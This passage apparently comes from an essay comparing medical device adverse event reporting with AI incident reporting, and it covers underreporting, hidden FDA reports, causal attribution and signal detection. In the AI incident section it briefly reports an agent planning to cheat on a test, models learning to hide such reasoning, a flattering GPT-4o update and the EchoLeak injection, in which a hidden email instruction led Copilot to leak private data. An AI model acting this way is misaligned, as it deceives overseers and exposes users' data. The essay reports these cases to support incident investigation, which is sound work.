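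The GAO's 1986 report recommended that the FDA explore a voluntary network built on a representative sample of hospitals. The Department of Health and Human Services objected that a similar effort in 1980 had failed because hospitals were reluctant to join. The FDA eventually built a network called MedSun (Medical Product Safety Network), with over 350 hospitals, nursing homes, clinics and other facilities.

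According to the follow-up notes to GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997), a review of hospitals' compliance with the 1990 law, the FDA received 0.045 reports per hospital before the MedSun network, and hospitals in the network average about 7.5 per year. If the earlier figure is also annual, as it seems to be, the average hospital had been sending the FDA one report every 22 years, and MedSun members send about 167 times as many.

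That ratio exaggerates what recruitment can do. Hospitals that volunteer for a safety network are probably more diligent than average, and the earlier figure leaves out injuries that hospitals reported to manufacturers, as the law required. Still, diligence alone is unlikely to explain a factor of 167. The failures were already happening before hospitals joined, and MedSun gave staff a reason and a route to report them. In return, the FDA sends members information on the issues they raise.

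The 1997 review also suggested a way to find hospitals that fail to report. If a manufacturer reports a death at a hospital that has filed nothing, the hospital may have broken the law. The FDA later sent letters to hospitals that might not be complying.

Comparing two lists in this way can also give a rough estimate of how many deaths both miss. Suppose hospitals report 40 deaths, manufacturers report 60, and 20 deaths appear on both lists. The hospitals caught 20 of the manufacturers' 60, or a third. If they caught a third of all deaths, the true total is 120. The two lists together contain 80 different deaths, so 40 went unreported. This calculation assumes that the lists are independent, but device reports aren't, because manufacturers often learn of a death from the hospital. A death that the hospital doesn't disclose is likely to be missing from both lists, so the real total would probably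 be higher than 120.

### Why people do not report

Most health professionals approve of reporting, but many don't know how to do it. In the pooled surveys, 94% agreed that reporting makes patients safer, but 42% were unaware of the program for monitoring adverse events, and only 19% had attended any training. In that review's Saudi study of intensive care nurses, *Reporting adverse events related to medical devices* (Alsohime, Temsah and colleagues, 2019), over 66% had experienced technical or use errors with devices, but only 2% could correctly name the national system for reporting them. Similarly, slightly more than half of the American hospital professionals in the GAO's 1980s survey did not know that the FDA had a reporting program.

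People who know where to report still face other obstacles. Bhosale and colleagues list lack of time, paperwork, fear of legal consequences and the absence of any incentive. They also describe interviews with 22 Canadian physicians, who lacked motivation to report and regarded adverse events as an expected part of practice. This last attitude prevents reporting at an earlier step than the other obstacles. A surgeon who sees a failed implant as an expected part of surgery has noticed the event but hasn't classed it as a device problem, and so never considers reporting it.

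Writing a report takes work, and the people who benefit are strangers at other hospitals. This would explain why warranties mattered in the GAO's survey, since a hospital with a warranty got a free repair for calling. It would also explain part of MedSun's success.

Bhosale and colleagues recommend training and cite studies in which it raised reporting rates. Training should help people who don't know that a reporting program exists. It seems less likely to help a nurse who fears that a report about a mistyped dose will be used in a lawsuit, or one who doesn't have twenty minutes to spare at the end of a shift. Patients have even less contact with the reporting system. More and more devices are used at home, where, as Mishali and colleagues point out, a patient or relative may be the first to see a problem and may not know that anyone wants it reported.

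### Manufacturers that report late

Once a manufacturer knows of an event, US law leaves it little discretion. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, checked how often companies met the 30-day limit. For each manufacturer report that the FDA received from September 2019 through December 2022, they compared the date on which the company said it had learned of the event with the date on which the FDA got the report. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, the journal publisher's summary, gives these totals:

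| Time from company's knowledge to FDA's receipt | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Date missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The summary's headline figure of over 1.2 million reports that missed the deadline includes 685,094 with unusable dates, which may or may not have been late. The late share of all reports was therefore between 13.5%, if all of those were on time, and 29%, if all were late. Among reports with usable dates, it was 16%.

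Late reports included 1,004 deaths and 198,051 injuries. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those on high-risk (class III) devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those on low-risk (class I) devices.

Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8% of all late reports, according to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025). The devices with many late reports included infusion pumps and glucose monitors. An average of 16% late would be tolerable if the delays were spread evenly, because the other 84% of reports would still reveal a problem in time. Because the delays were concentrated, anyone watching MAUDE for trouble with one of those 13 devices could have seen few reports for months while the company accumulated others it had not yet submitted.

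Regulatory Focus, a news service for regulatory professionals, says that late reports tended to arrive in large batches. All of the late reports on one glucose monitor came in during the month of its recall, too late to warn outsiders. Philips accumulated thousands of reports before it notified the FDA, according to MedTech Dive, a trade news site.

Everhart and colleagues could not determine why companies reported late, and some delays may have innocent causes. They also had to rely on the companies' own dates. A company that recorded a date later than the true one would appear to have reported on time, so the real delays could be longer. The study covers only reports that companies eventually submitted. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association, a trade group, did not respond when HealthDay requested comment for *Makers Drag Feet Reporting Medical Device Side Effects*.

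The concentration of late reports makes the problem easier to fix. Everhart and colleagues recommend more active enforcement by the FDA, which could focus on a few manufacturers. If those three manufacturers had reported on time for those 13 devices, the late share among dated reports would have fallen from 16% to about 7%. Regulatory Focus describes a more radical proposal from Madris Tomes, a former FDA analyst who now runs a website for searching device reports. Tomes wants the FDA to require physicians to report faulty devices directly to the agency instead of going through the manufacturer first. This would remove a step, but the FDA would then have to read and sort the physicians' reports.

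### Reports that the public could not see

A report can also reach the regulator on time but be missing from the database that doctors and researchers search. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, was helping to remove an appendix in Pittsburgh when the stapler, which cuts and seals tissue, locked up. He later searched MAUDE for similar cases and found nothing. But in a survey of leading surgeons, more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

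*Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, an investigation by KFF Health News (then Kaiser Health News), describes how the FDA exempted some surgical stapler makers from filing individual public reports under its alternative summary reporting program. Their reports went into an internal database instead. In 2016, companies filed 84 public reports of stapler injuries and malfunctions, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the internal database. A surgeon who searched the public MAUDE database that year could see less than 1% of the stapler reports the FDA had.

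Larry Kessler, the former FDA official who proposed the program, recalled that a staff of about 15 was receiving thousands of reports each month, many so alike that reading them one by one was "mind-numbing". Under the program, reviewers could instead scan each company's spreadsheet for new problems or sudden increases. At the launch, which Kessler dates to 2000, the FDA published a list of the few exempted devices.

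The program later grew to cover about 100 devices, and the FDA stopped publishing the list. Companies reported at least 1.1 million incidents through it from 2016 until the investigation came out in 2019. Robert Califf, the FDA's deputy commissioner and then commissioner between 2015 and 2017, had never heard of the program.

Other exemptions also let manufacturers combine many events in one report. Makers of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports pelvic organs, could file a single public injury report and attach a spreadsheet of injuries alleged in lawsuits. One such report covered 1,175 patients but appeared in MAUDE as a single report. The original program did not cover deaths, but a separate exemption for data from patient registries did. One filing under that exemption covered 347 deaths among patients with a device that repairs leaking heart valves.

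The FDA defended the program as efficient, and a spokeswoman said it covered well-known problems and let the agency review events without any loss of quality. Companies argued that summaries prevent double counting when a company learns of the same death from both a registry and a hospital. These are reasonable arguments for letting companies send summaries to the regulator, but not for keeping the summaries from the public. The secrecy could also help sales. A former device company manager told KFF Health News that a sales representative could print out a product's public reports and not mention the rest.

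In 2019 the FDA announced the end of the program and, in June, released 5.7 million of the hidden reports. It began a review of stapler safety soon after the story appeared and later tightened its oversight of staplers. The agency had been receiving thousands of stapler reports a year, so the failure in this case came after the reports reached it. Outsiders who might have pressed for action sooner could not see the evidence.

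According to Medical Device Developments' *Learn from failure*, a separate program still lets companies report less serious malfunctions in quarterly summaries. It excludes deaths and serious injuries, and all of its reports go into MAUDE.

But some unpublished exemptions continued. The BMJ study that Kenner describes, published in November 2026, found that device makers increasingly relied on summary reporting. In 11% of the summary reports, the company wrongly stated that the report covered a single event. This led to an undercount of nearly 12,000 events, which is small compared with two million reports a year.

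The study's other findings look more serious. In 57% of the summary reports, the company described an adverse event without identifying any problem with the device or its use, and in 38% it chose "insufficient information" as the device problem. An analyst who learns that a report covers thirty events can correct the count, but nobody outside the company can fill in a missing description of the problem.

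### A thousand AI failures

The same arithmetic applies to AI, except that people notice a smaller share of the failures. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 harmful but plausible-looking answers, people notice 10% of them, and 1% of the noticed failures are reported to a regulator. The regulator receives 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1 report.

Both percentages are illustrative, but they are based on data. Potts and Sudhof classed 12% of the failures in their ChatGPT sample as visible, and the GAO's survey found that 1% of known problems reached the FDA when reporting was voluntary. AI users also have similar reasons not to report failures. A user who spots a bad answer can ask again or try another chatbot, much as hospitals replaced a broken part without reporting it.

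If each of an AI system's 1,000 failures has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a report, a regulator will receive one report on average, but has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of receiving none. With the same number of failures and the same reporting habits, an infusion pump whose failures people notice 90% of the time would generate nine reports on average, and the regulator would almost always receive at least one. If the AI system fails 100 times a week, the first report will take ten weeks on average and the third will take thirty, even if everyone who reports a failure does so immediately.

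A regulator or developer could try to improve either step:

| Case | Failures noticed | Noticed failures that reach a regulator | Reports from 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 1% | 1 |
| People notice everything but report no more often | 100% | 1% | 10 |
| Both steps improve fivefold | 50% | 5% | 25 |
| Every noticed failure reaches the regulator | 10% | 100% | 100 |

On these numbers, a reporting duty that everybody obeyed would do the most good. It would increase the number of reported failures a hundredfold, to 100, and MedSun's experience suggests that very large increases are possible. Another 900 failures would still go unreported, and they would differ in kind from the 100 reported.

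Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 failures are glaring and 900 are subtle, and that people notice 91 of the glaring ones and 9 of the subtle ones. Even if they report every failure they notice, 91% of the reports in the regulator's file would describe glaring failures, which make up only 10% of the total. A developer who fixed problems in the order they appeared in that file would start with the glaring ones. Fixing those could reduce the number of reports by up to 91%, but the 900 subtle failures would continue.

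### When a few reports are enough

A warning system doesn't need every report. A fire department can respond to a fire even if only one neighbor in fifty calls. The GAO wrote in 1986 that the FDA may not need to know about every device problem in hospitals, but it thought missing 99% of them was too much for any effective system.

The objection holds for harms that are striking and easy to recognize. When Llama 2 answered that Californians could vote by text message, one report would have been enough, because anyone could repeat the question and look up the law. Some device failures are like this too. MedSun's 350 facilities send about 2,600 reports a year, a tiny fraction of what the FDA receives, but according to the GAO's notes, they often give the agency its first sign of a problem. A few detailed reports from people who know what to look for can be worth more than thousands that say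 "insufficient information".

It also holds when the reports are few but representative. If a regulator received a random 1% of 100,000 failures, it would have 1,000 cases, and the mix of failures among them would closely match the mix in the whole. The sample of hospitals that the GAO proposed was attractive for this reason. Voluntary reports are not a random sample, because the people who send them choose which failures to mention.

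The objection fails for harms that look like ordinary misfortune. If an AI tool understates the urgency of some patients' symptoms, a few more patients get worse. Three reports of this would not stand out, because hospital patients get worse every day for other reasons.

Report counts are also an unreliable guide to trends when the share of events that people report changes. Medtronic, a large device maker, reported 1,000 malfunctions and injuries involving surgical staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018. KFF Health News connects the jump with the end of the company's reporting exemption. Someone looking only at the public totals could have concluded that the staples had become eleven times as dangerous. Conversely, if users grow tired of reporting a chatbot's errors, the reports will fall and the product will seem to improve.

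Even when reports lead to a warning, it can take a long time. In a study of FDA safety communications covered by Regulatory Focus, the median time from a device's approval or clearance to the warning was 10 years. Poor reporting is not the only cause, since an implant may work well for years before it fails. But an AI developer that replaces its model twice a year would have retired the faulty version long before such a warning arrived, and might have carried the same fault into twenty later versions.

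## Attribution: deciding whether the product caused the harm

Even a report that arrives on time can be wrong about the cause. Attribution means deciding whether a product contributed to a harm and, if it did, through which component or act. The manufacturer's engineers could test the infusion pump that ran ten times too fast by setting it to 2 milliliters an hour and measuring what came out. Few cases are that easy, and an AI system may have changed several times between the harm and the investigation.

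### Four questions on one form

An adverse event report runs together four separate questions:

- Did the harm happen while somebody was using the product?
- Did the product contribute to it?
- Which component failed?
- Was it a fault in the product, or misuse?

MAUDE has a single field for event type, and its main options are death, injury and malfunction. The first two describe what happened to the patient, while malfunction describes the device. Counting the reports marked "death" gives the number of deaths that reporters linked with a device, which may differ greatly from the number the device caused.

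Babic and colleagues reviewed reports on AI devices and found only two marked as deaths, both of people who used the same app-based blood glucose meter. In November 2018 a woman called the company to report that her husband had died, but his death later proved unrelated to the meter. In February 2019 another caller reported a spouse's death but said the spouse had many health problems, and nothing indicated that the meter was involved. The FDA says a report should be marked as a death only if the reporter believes the device was or may have been a factor, so on this evidence neither report should have been.

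The same review describes a harder case from January 2019. A hospital patient had a negative result from HeartFlow Analysis, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a scan. The patient later developed serious chest pain, a CT scan showed that the result was wrong, and doctors urgently referred the patient for a heart procedure. HeartFlow reported an injury. Its investigation then traced the error to an analyst's mistake and found no problem with the software.

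Babic and colleagues consider "injury" an inaccurate label here because the device itself was not at fault. But the label is defensible because the reporting rule covers user error, which often reflects a design problem, according to FDA's guidance *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016). If a product needs an analyst to work, an analyst's mistake is one of the ways it can fail. Still, a researcher would be wrong to count the injury as a failure of the algorithm, and could not tell that from the event type.

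Even when a product clearly contributed to the harm, the report's narrative often leaves out which part failed. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports about devices that contain AI. They judged that 108 (25%) might involve the AI, while another 148 (34%) gave too little information to tell. Counting all 429 as AI safety reports would therefore have been wrong for at least 173 of them (40%), and the reports didn't contain enough information to work out the correct number.

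Companies can't always fill these gaps. In one glucose meter report, the manufacturer wrote that the user had refused to troubleshoot, and in another that the user never answered its messages. When the company did get answers in another case, the cause turned out to be an expired cartridge of test strips that the user had loaded, but the report still went into MAUDE as a malfunction.

Separating product faults from misuse helps decide who pays for harm, but it helps less with preventing it. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices and found that use-related problems were the most common trigger for recalls. A company that classified all such problems as customer mistakes would have overlooked the most common reason for recalling products like its own.

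### Deaths under other headings

The glucose meter reports counted deaths that they should not have, but MAUDE also contains many reports in which a patient died and the reporter did not mark the report as a death. Lalani and colleagues (2021), in *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*, used a language-processing program to search reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020 for phrases such as "patient expired". It flagged 290,141 reports. Reporters had marked 151,145 of these as deaths. The other 139,000 or so were marked as injuries, malfunctions or something else, or not marked at all.

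The researchers then read a random sample of 1,000 reports from that remainder and found that the patient had died in 23% of them (95% confidence interval 20% to 25%). At that rate, the whole remainder would contain about 31,552 deaths. Adding the 151,145 gives a total of about 182,700 deaths, 17% of which reporters had filed under other headings. An earlier study of two heart devices, summarized in CTSNet's *Miscategorization of Deaths in the US Food and Drug Administration Adverse Events*, found similar shares, 17.5% for the Sapien 3, a replacement valve, and 24.7% for the MitraClip, which repairs leaking valves.

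Not all of the 31,552 flagged reports are mistakes. If a patient with an implant dies in a car crash, the narrative will mention the death, but the reporter will be right not to label the report as a death. Heart pumps made up 13.3% of the flagged reports, according to MedTech Dive, and people who need a heart pump are often already close to death. Madris Kinard, a co-author and former FDA official, said that a mislabeled report does not always mean an unsafe device caused the death. However, Lalani and colleagues point out that the FDA also wants the death label used when the cause is unknown, so uncertainty is not a good reason to choose "malfunction".

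How much harm the mislabeling does depends on how the FDA reviews reports. Lalani and colleagues write that the agency routinely reviews all reports marked as deaths but not all of the others. An FDA spokesperson told MedTech Dive that it reviews every report. Both statements could be true if "review" can mean anything from a physician's careful reading to a glance. The FDA was receiving about 150,000 reports a month in 2021, up from about 65,000 in 2014, and it is hard to believe that each was read carefully. The person choosing the label usually works for the manufacturer, which has an interest in the milder one.

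### Would the harm have happened anyway?

The usual test of cause is whether the harm would have happened without the product. It almost certainly would not have for the patient whose pump ran too fast. When a patient was already very ill, though, often nobody can say, because even an autopsy can't show how that patient would have done with a different pump.

With AI, it is also unclear what "without the product" means. The alternative to an AI summary of a patient's record could be no summary, one written by a tired junior doctor, one from last month's version of the system, or a correct one from the same system. The AI might count as a cause of harm compared with the last alternative and still be better than the others, so an investigator has to choose one comparison and record it.

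Tian and Pearl, in *Probabilities of causation*, define the quantity at stake in counterfactual terms. In the version that matters here, it is the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the product, given that the person did use the product and did suffer the harm. Researchers can't observe this for one person, but they can estimate it for a group. If R₁ is the risk of harm among users and R₀ is the risk among similar people who don't use the product, the relative risk (RR) is R₁/R₀, and

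probability of causation = (R₁ − R₀)/R₁ = (RR − 1)/RR

If 15 in every 1,000 users suffer a certain harm, compared with 10 in every 1,000 non-users, the relative risk is 1.5. Ten of the 15 harms would have happened anyway, so the other five, or one third, are attributable to the product. If all an investigator knows about a patient is that they are one of the 15, the estimated probability that the product caused their harm is also one third. This probability reaches one half at a relative risk of 2, which is why courts that ask whether a cause was more likely than not are interested in that threshold.

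This calculation depends on strong assumptions, including that users and non-users are alike in everything else that affects the risk. If doctors used an AI tool mainly for their most difficult patients, who do worse with or without it, the relative risk would be above 1 even if the tool were harmless.

The calculation also assumes that the product never prevents the harm it sometimes causes. That is reasonable for asbestos but not for AI, which people use because it helps. In the example, the tool might have protected 5 of the 10 patients who would otherwise have come to harm, and injured 10 others. There would still be 15 harms and a relative risk of 1.5, but the tool would have caused 10 of the 15. From the two rates alone, the share of harms the tool caused could be anything from one third to all of them, since between 0 and 10 of the 15 harmed patients would have come to harm anyway.

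A tool can even look protective while causing most of the harm that remains. If it saves 8 of the 10 and injures 4 others, 6 patients per 1,000 are harmed, so the relative risk is 0.6 and the formula gives a negative number. Yet 4 of those 6 patients would have been fine without the tool. Its developer could truthfully say that it reduces harm overall, but would be wrong to deny that it injured those four.

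Timing causes a similar gap. Greenland and Robins distinguish excess cases, which the usual formula counts, from all cases in which exposure helped cause the disease. The second number can be much larger. If a bad output causes a patient to die this week who would otherwise have died later in the month, the month's total doesn't change, so the formula misses that death.

The philosopher Alex Broadbent, quoted in Schachtman Law's *Broadbent on the Relative Risk > 2 Argument*, concludes that the formula gives a lower bound. A relative risk above 2 can establish causation without other evidence, but one below 2 does not disprove it. This seems right if the comparison between users and non-users is fair. If it isn't, the true figure can also be lower than the formula's result.

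### Which device was it?

Anyone who wants to compare risks has to know which product and version each patient used. *As AI enters the operating room*, a Reuters special report, describes a navigation system for sinus surgery that had been on sale for about three years when its maker added a machine-learning algorithm in 2021. By then the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. A rise in reports after the change would not by itself show that the algorithm was responsible. To find out, an investigator would need to know the software version involved in each report and, as the denominator, the number of operations done with each version.

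For physical devices, the FDA uses the unique device identifier (UDI), a code on the label. One part identifies the manufacturer and model, and the other can give the individual item's lot, serial number and expiry date. In MAUDE, the FDA publishes the model part but redacts serial numbers, and the guidance for manufacturers treats an implant's serial number as personal information about the patient. This makes some sense, but it means that an outsider can't tell whether three reports concern one bad pump or three. Kinard, then named Tomes, urged the FDA to stop redacting the identifier, according to Regulatory Focus, and argued that direct reports that included it would "greatly speed the time to identify signals".

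The code is even more useful in patients' records, where it would let researchers compare everyone who received one model with everyone who received another. Hospitals' claims to Medicare had no field for it, so when the Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services examined the costs of seven recalled or prematurely failed heart devices, auditors had to work out by other means which patients had which device. In 2017 the Inspector General estimated that Medicare had spent about $1.5 billion on care related to those devices. Better records would have prevented only some of that spending, but Medicare will keep paying for failing devices if it can't identify them.

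### The same record for an AI system

An investigator learns about as much from a chatbot's name as from the words "infusion pump", because the same name can cover many versions, and two businesses that use an identical model may get very different behavior from it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the information an investigator would need instead. The examples in the table come from that paper, except for the one on settings.

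| What to record | A failure it could help explain |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, with a log of changes | In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o overly flattering |
| System prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message | In May 2025 a changed prompt led xAI's Grok to raise a South African political topic in unrelated conversations |
| Settings, such as temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of words) and the random seed | The same question gets a right answer on Monday and a wrong one on Tuesday |
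| Retrieved documents and other outside text | A web page contains false information |
| Tools, with their versions and error messages | A support agent gives generic advice because it has hit a limit on looking up orders |

Often no single organization holds all the information needed to attribute a harm. The developer knows how the model changed, while the deployer may be the only one with the documents and the tool errors. The deployer can also rewrite the system prompt quickly, whereas a pump's serial number stays the same for as long as the pump is in use.

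Ezell and colleagues sort causes into three kinds. System factors come from how people built the agent, contextual factors come from its task and surroundings, and cognitive errors are visible flaws in what it did, such as overlooking an input. They stress that the term "cognitive errors" doesn't imply a human-like mind. An incident usually involves more than one kind of cause. For example, researchers found a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, called EchoLeak, in which a malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. The email was part of the context, Copilot's filters failed to stop it, and the model followed instructions that did not come from its user. Public advisories described what happened but left out the details needed to say exactly why the model complied. To find out, an investigator would want the email, the intermediate prompts, the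 outputs, and a record of the defenses before and after Microsoft's fix.

The paper recommends that an incident report contain the exact version, the non-sensitive settings, a description of the tools and a redacted log. It also recommends that developers and deployers keep the complete log and show it to investigators on request. Some would struggle to do so. When the paper came out, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose to have nothing stored.

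Keeping conversations for only a short time protects privacy and is adequate for failures that people notice at once, but it works poorly for plausible-looking failures, which people discover late. If an AI gives a voter last election's rule and the ballot is rejected as a result, the conversation may be gone by the time the voter finds out. Medical device manufacturers have to keep their event files for two years or the expected life of the device, whichever is longer. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions. That seems a better compromise than keeping everything.

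Many current models also produce a reasoning trace, a written record of intermediate steps. OpenAI researchers found one agent's trace that described its plan to cheat on a test by skipping it. But a trace does not always reflect how the model reached its answer, and training that penalizes incriminating traces can teach a model to hide the behavior. An investigator should treat a trace as a lead and check it against what the agent did.

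### Replaying a case

With a complete log, investigators can run the case again, which no hospital can do with a patient. Ezell and colleagues note that this requires the same model version and running conditions, and sometimes access to the model's internals. It also requires some statistics, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. Even with a fixed random seed, small numerical differences between computers can change an early word and, as a result, the text that follows.

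One replay therefore proves little, because the error may fail to recur by chance. If a system makes an error once in 1,000 runs on average, there is about a 90% chance that 100 replays won't reproduce it (0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.905). If the error appears in 14 of 200 replays, the investigator knows that this combination of model, prompt and documents can produce it, at a rate probably between 4% and 11%.

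Replays are more useful for comparing causes. An investigator who suspects a retrieved document can run the case 200 times with the document and 200 times without it. If the answer is wrong in 60 runs with the document and 20 without, the relative risk is 3, and the share of wrong answers attributable to the document is (3 − 1)/3, or two thirds. Everything else is identical, so comparing unlike groups is mostly no longer a concern. The calculation still assumes that the document corrected no errors, though it may have corrected some while introducing others.

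Replaying an incident has limits. An agent may take a different step in the replay and request a web page that nobody saved, or the developer may have retired the model. The most important limit is that a replay reproduces only the system's output. It can show that the system would often have given the wrong dose, but not whether the nurse would have believed it or how the patient would have fared.

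### A wrong summary and a very sick patient

In another invented case, an AI system summarizes the long record of an 84-year-old woman with a failing heart. It wrongly lists her kidneys as normal, although a test from the previous month shows they are weak. The admitting doctor skims the summary and signs it. That night a second doctor relies on the signed note and orders a painkiller that can damage weak kidneys. Two days later her kidneys fail. Suppose that 60% of patients this ill suffer kidney failure without the drug and 75% with it.

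Whether the harm happened "during use" is already debatable, because the second doctor never opened the AI tool and may not know the hospital has one. If a report form has a field for the device in use, the person filling it out might leave it blank.

Among 100 such patients, 75 would have kidney failure with the drug and 60 without it. The relative risk is therefore 75/60 = 1.25, which means the probability that the drug caused her kidney failure is at least 20%. It can't be more than 53% (40/75), because only 40 of the 100 would have avoided kidney failure without the drug. The probability that the faulty summary caused the harm is lower, because a correct summary might not have stopped the order. If it would have done so four times out of five, the lower bound falls to 16%. She would most likely have had kidney failure anyway, though nobody can know for sure.

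Finding the faulty component is easier, as long as someone kept the log. If the test result is missing from the text the model received, the search step failed to supply it; otherwise, the model misread or ignored it. The hospital could check this in a few minutes, even though the question about the patient will never be answered.

The first doctor should have checked the summary and the second could have looked up the test, so "user error" would be an accurate entry on the form. But it would be a mistake to stop there because, as the mammogram experiment showed, even experts often miss a wrong suggestion. If a product is safe only when people make a check they often fail to make, its designers have a problem to solve. The kidney failure may have happened only because the wrong summary, the careless signature and the night order all occurred. Each would then pass the counterfactual test,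 and their shares of the blame needn't add up to 100%.

### Suspicion or proof

Babic and colleagues think it would be very useful to have an independent investigation of serious injuries and deaths before a report is filed, so that readers could be more confident that the device or its AI was involved. There are good reasons to do this. It would have kept the two unrelated deaths out of the glucose meter reports, and an agency that receives 150,000 reports a month would benefit from fewer bad ones. It is also unfair to a company when the public treats an unverified report as proof that its product caused the harm.

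But requiring proof of cause before a report would exclude the harms that are hardest to see. Suppose 1,000 patients like the woman with the failing heart all receive the drug because of a wrong summary. About 750 suffer kidney failure, but 600 would have suffered it anyway, so the error has harmed at least 150 people. If the 20% estimate is the only evidence in each case, no investigator could conclude that the error was the more likely cause of any one patient's kidney failure, and a rule requiring that conclusion would produce no reports.

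The FDA requires manufacturers to report an event when they suspect that a device contributed to the harm. Under its guidance for manufacturers, a professional opinion can be enough to make an event reportable. The company need not report if a doctor, nurse, risk manager or biomedical engineer can reasonably conclude that the device did not contribute, but it must keep the reasoning on file. When a company can't tell which of several of its devices was responsible, the FDA wants a separate report for each. This inflates the counts but avoids leaving out the responsible device because someone guessed wrong.

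Suspicion is the better threshold for AI too, as long as it requires more than a person having used the product. If 100 million people use a chatbot and 0.5% of them die each year, about 1,400 die on an average day, nearly all for unrelated reasons. A sensible minimum would be some reason to think that an output was wrong or harmful and that somebody relied on it. Reporters could then answer the four questions separately, with "unknown" allowed for each, and investigators could revise the answers as they learned more. In the case of the woman with the failing heart, the hospital could accurately report that the summary was wrong, that a doctor relied on it and that the effect on her was unknown.

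## Finding a signal in reports alone

A regulator can do little with one report that an AI summary was wrong if the effect on the patient is unknown. Fifty such reports about one product might be a signal, but it is hard to tell whether fifty is a lot without knowing how often people used the product. Disproportionality analysis avoids this problem by comparing the mix of complaints about one product with the mix about others. Drug safety researchers have long used this method, which needs only the reports themselves.

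### The two-by-two table

Suppose a regulator has 200 reports on one diagnostic product, and 40 of them carry the code "incorrect result". It also has 20,000 reports on all other products, and 1,000 of those carry the same code.

| | "Incorrect result" | Any other problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This product | a = 40 | b = 160 | 200 |
| All other products | c = 1,000 | d = 19,000 | 20,000 |

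The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the complaint's share of reports on this product by its share of reports on the others:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = 0.20/0.05 = 4

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) does the same with odds, the number of reports with the complaint divided by the number without it:

ROR = (a/b)/(c/d) = ad/bc = 4.75

In both cases, a ratio of 1 means the complaint is no more common among reports for this product than among reports for the rest. The 95% confidence interval for the ROR is exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]. In this example, it runs from 3.3 to 6.8.

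*Cardiovascular Safety Landscape of ADT in Prostate Cancer Treatment*, a study of drug reports, notes that no threshold is universally accepted. It uses a common set of criteria: at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, a chi-squared value of at least 4, and a confidence interval for the ROR that lies wholly above 1. Chi-squared measures how far the four counts are from what we would expect if the product and its comparison group had the same mix of complaints. In the example it is about 91, so the product easily meets the threshold for a signal, and somebody should read the 40 reports. *Androgenetic alopecia drugs and male infertility* applies the same thresholds along with two Bayesian ones, and warns against treating the ratios as estimates of risk.

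Ratios based on few reports are unreliable. If a product has only five reports and three of them are coded "incorrect result", its PRR is 0.60/0.05 = 12, three times that of the product with 40. Even if the product's true share were 5%, three or more of its five reports would carry that code by chance about one time in 860. A database with 10,000 such products would contain about a dozen false alarms for this code alone.

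Bayesian methods reduce this problem by first assuming that a product resembles the others, and moving away from that assumption only as reports accumulate. A simple version adds half a report to both the observed number and the number expected from other products' share. The product with five reports has an expected count of 0.25, so its ratio shrinks from 12 to (3 + 0.5)/(0.25 + 0.5), or 4.7. The product with 200 reports has an expected count of 10, so its ratio falls only from 4 to 3.9.

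*Gender and age variations in neuropsychiatric adverse events of cetirizine and levocetirizine* notes that Bayesian methods produce fewer false positives but may delay a signal. These methods shrink an estimate based on three reports of a real but rare fault just as much as one based on three reports that coincide by chance.

### Tests against known device problems

Researchers have rarely tested these methods on devices. For *Challenges Associated with the Safety Signal Detection Process for Medical Devices*, Pane, Verhamme and colleagues (2021) searched the literature up to January 2017 and found 24 relevant articles, only two of which applied disproportionality analysis to a database of device reports. They found no agreement on which method to prefer. Another review, *Medical device active surveillance of spontaneous reports*, recommends disproportionality analysis among other methods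 but notes that few examples have been published.

One of those examples concerns the Sprint Fidelis, a wire that connects an implanted defibrillator to the heart. Some of the wires fractured, and patients received unnecessary shocks. The FDA learned of the problem in January 2007, and Medtronic withdrew the product that October. *Disproportionality analysis for signal detection of implantable cardioverter-defibrillator-related adverse events* (2012) applied a Bayesian method to MAUDE reports on 11 brands of wire. In the 2006 reports, the Fidelis had the highest scores for both fractures and unnecessary shocks. An analyst who ran the test at the end of 2006 would have seen this signal about nine months before the withdrawal, but only weeks before the FDA learned of the problem.

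Australia's regulator withdrew pelvic mesh for treating prolapse in November 2017 after some women suffered severe chronic pain. *Signal detection of adverse events in medical devices using natural language processing* (Kelly, Stanford and colleagues, 2026) provides a more detailed test by examining whether the regulator's own reports could have revealed the problem sooner. The reports are free text without standard codes, so the researchers used a program that groups words which tend to occur together. They counted a report as a pain report if at least 5% of its text belonged to the "pain" group. Clinicians read the 102 pelvic mesh reports and found that 70 described pain. The program identified all 70 and wrongly counted 7 of the other 32.

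Kelly and colleagues then compared pelvic mesh with other surgical mesh every three months. The earliest date at which all three statistical methods gave a signal was the third quarter of 2014, three years before the withdrawal. Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely, so they tightened the thresholds to hold the overall risk at 5%. To check this, they shuffled the labels on the mesh reports 1,000 times, so that any signal would be false. They also ran 1,000 simulations of the real comparison with realistic errors in classifying the reports.

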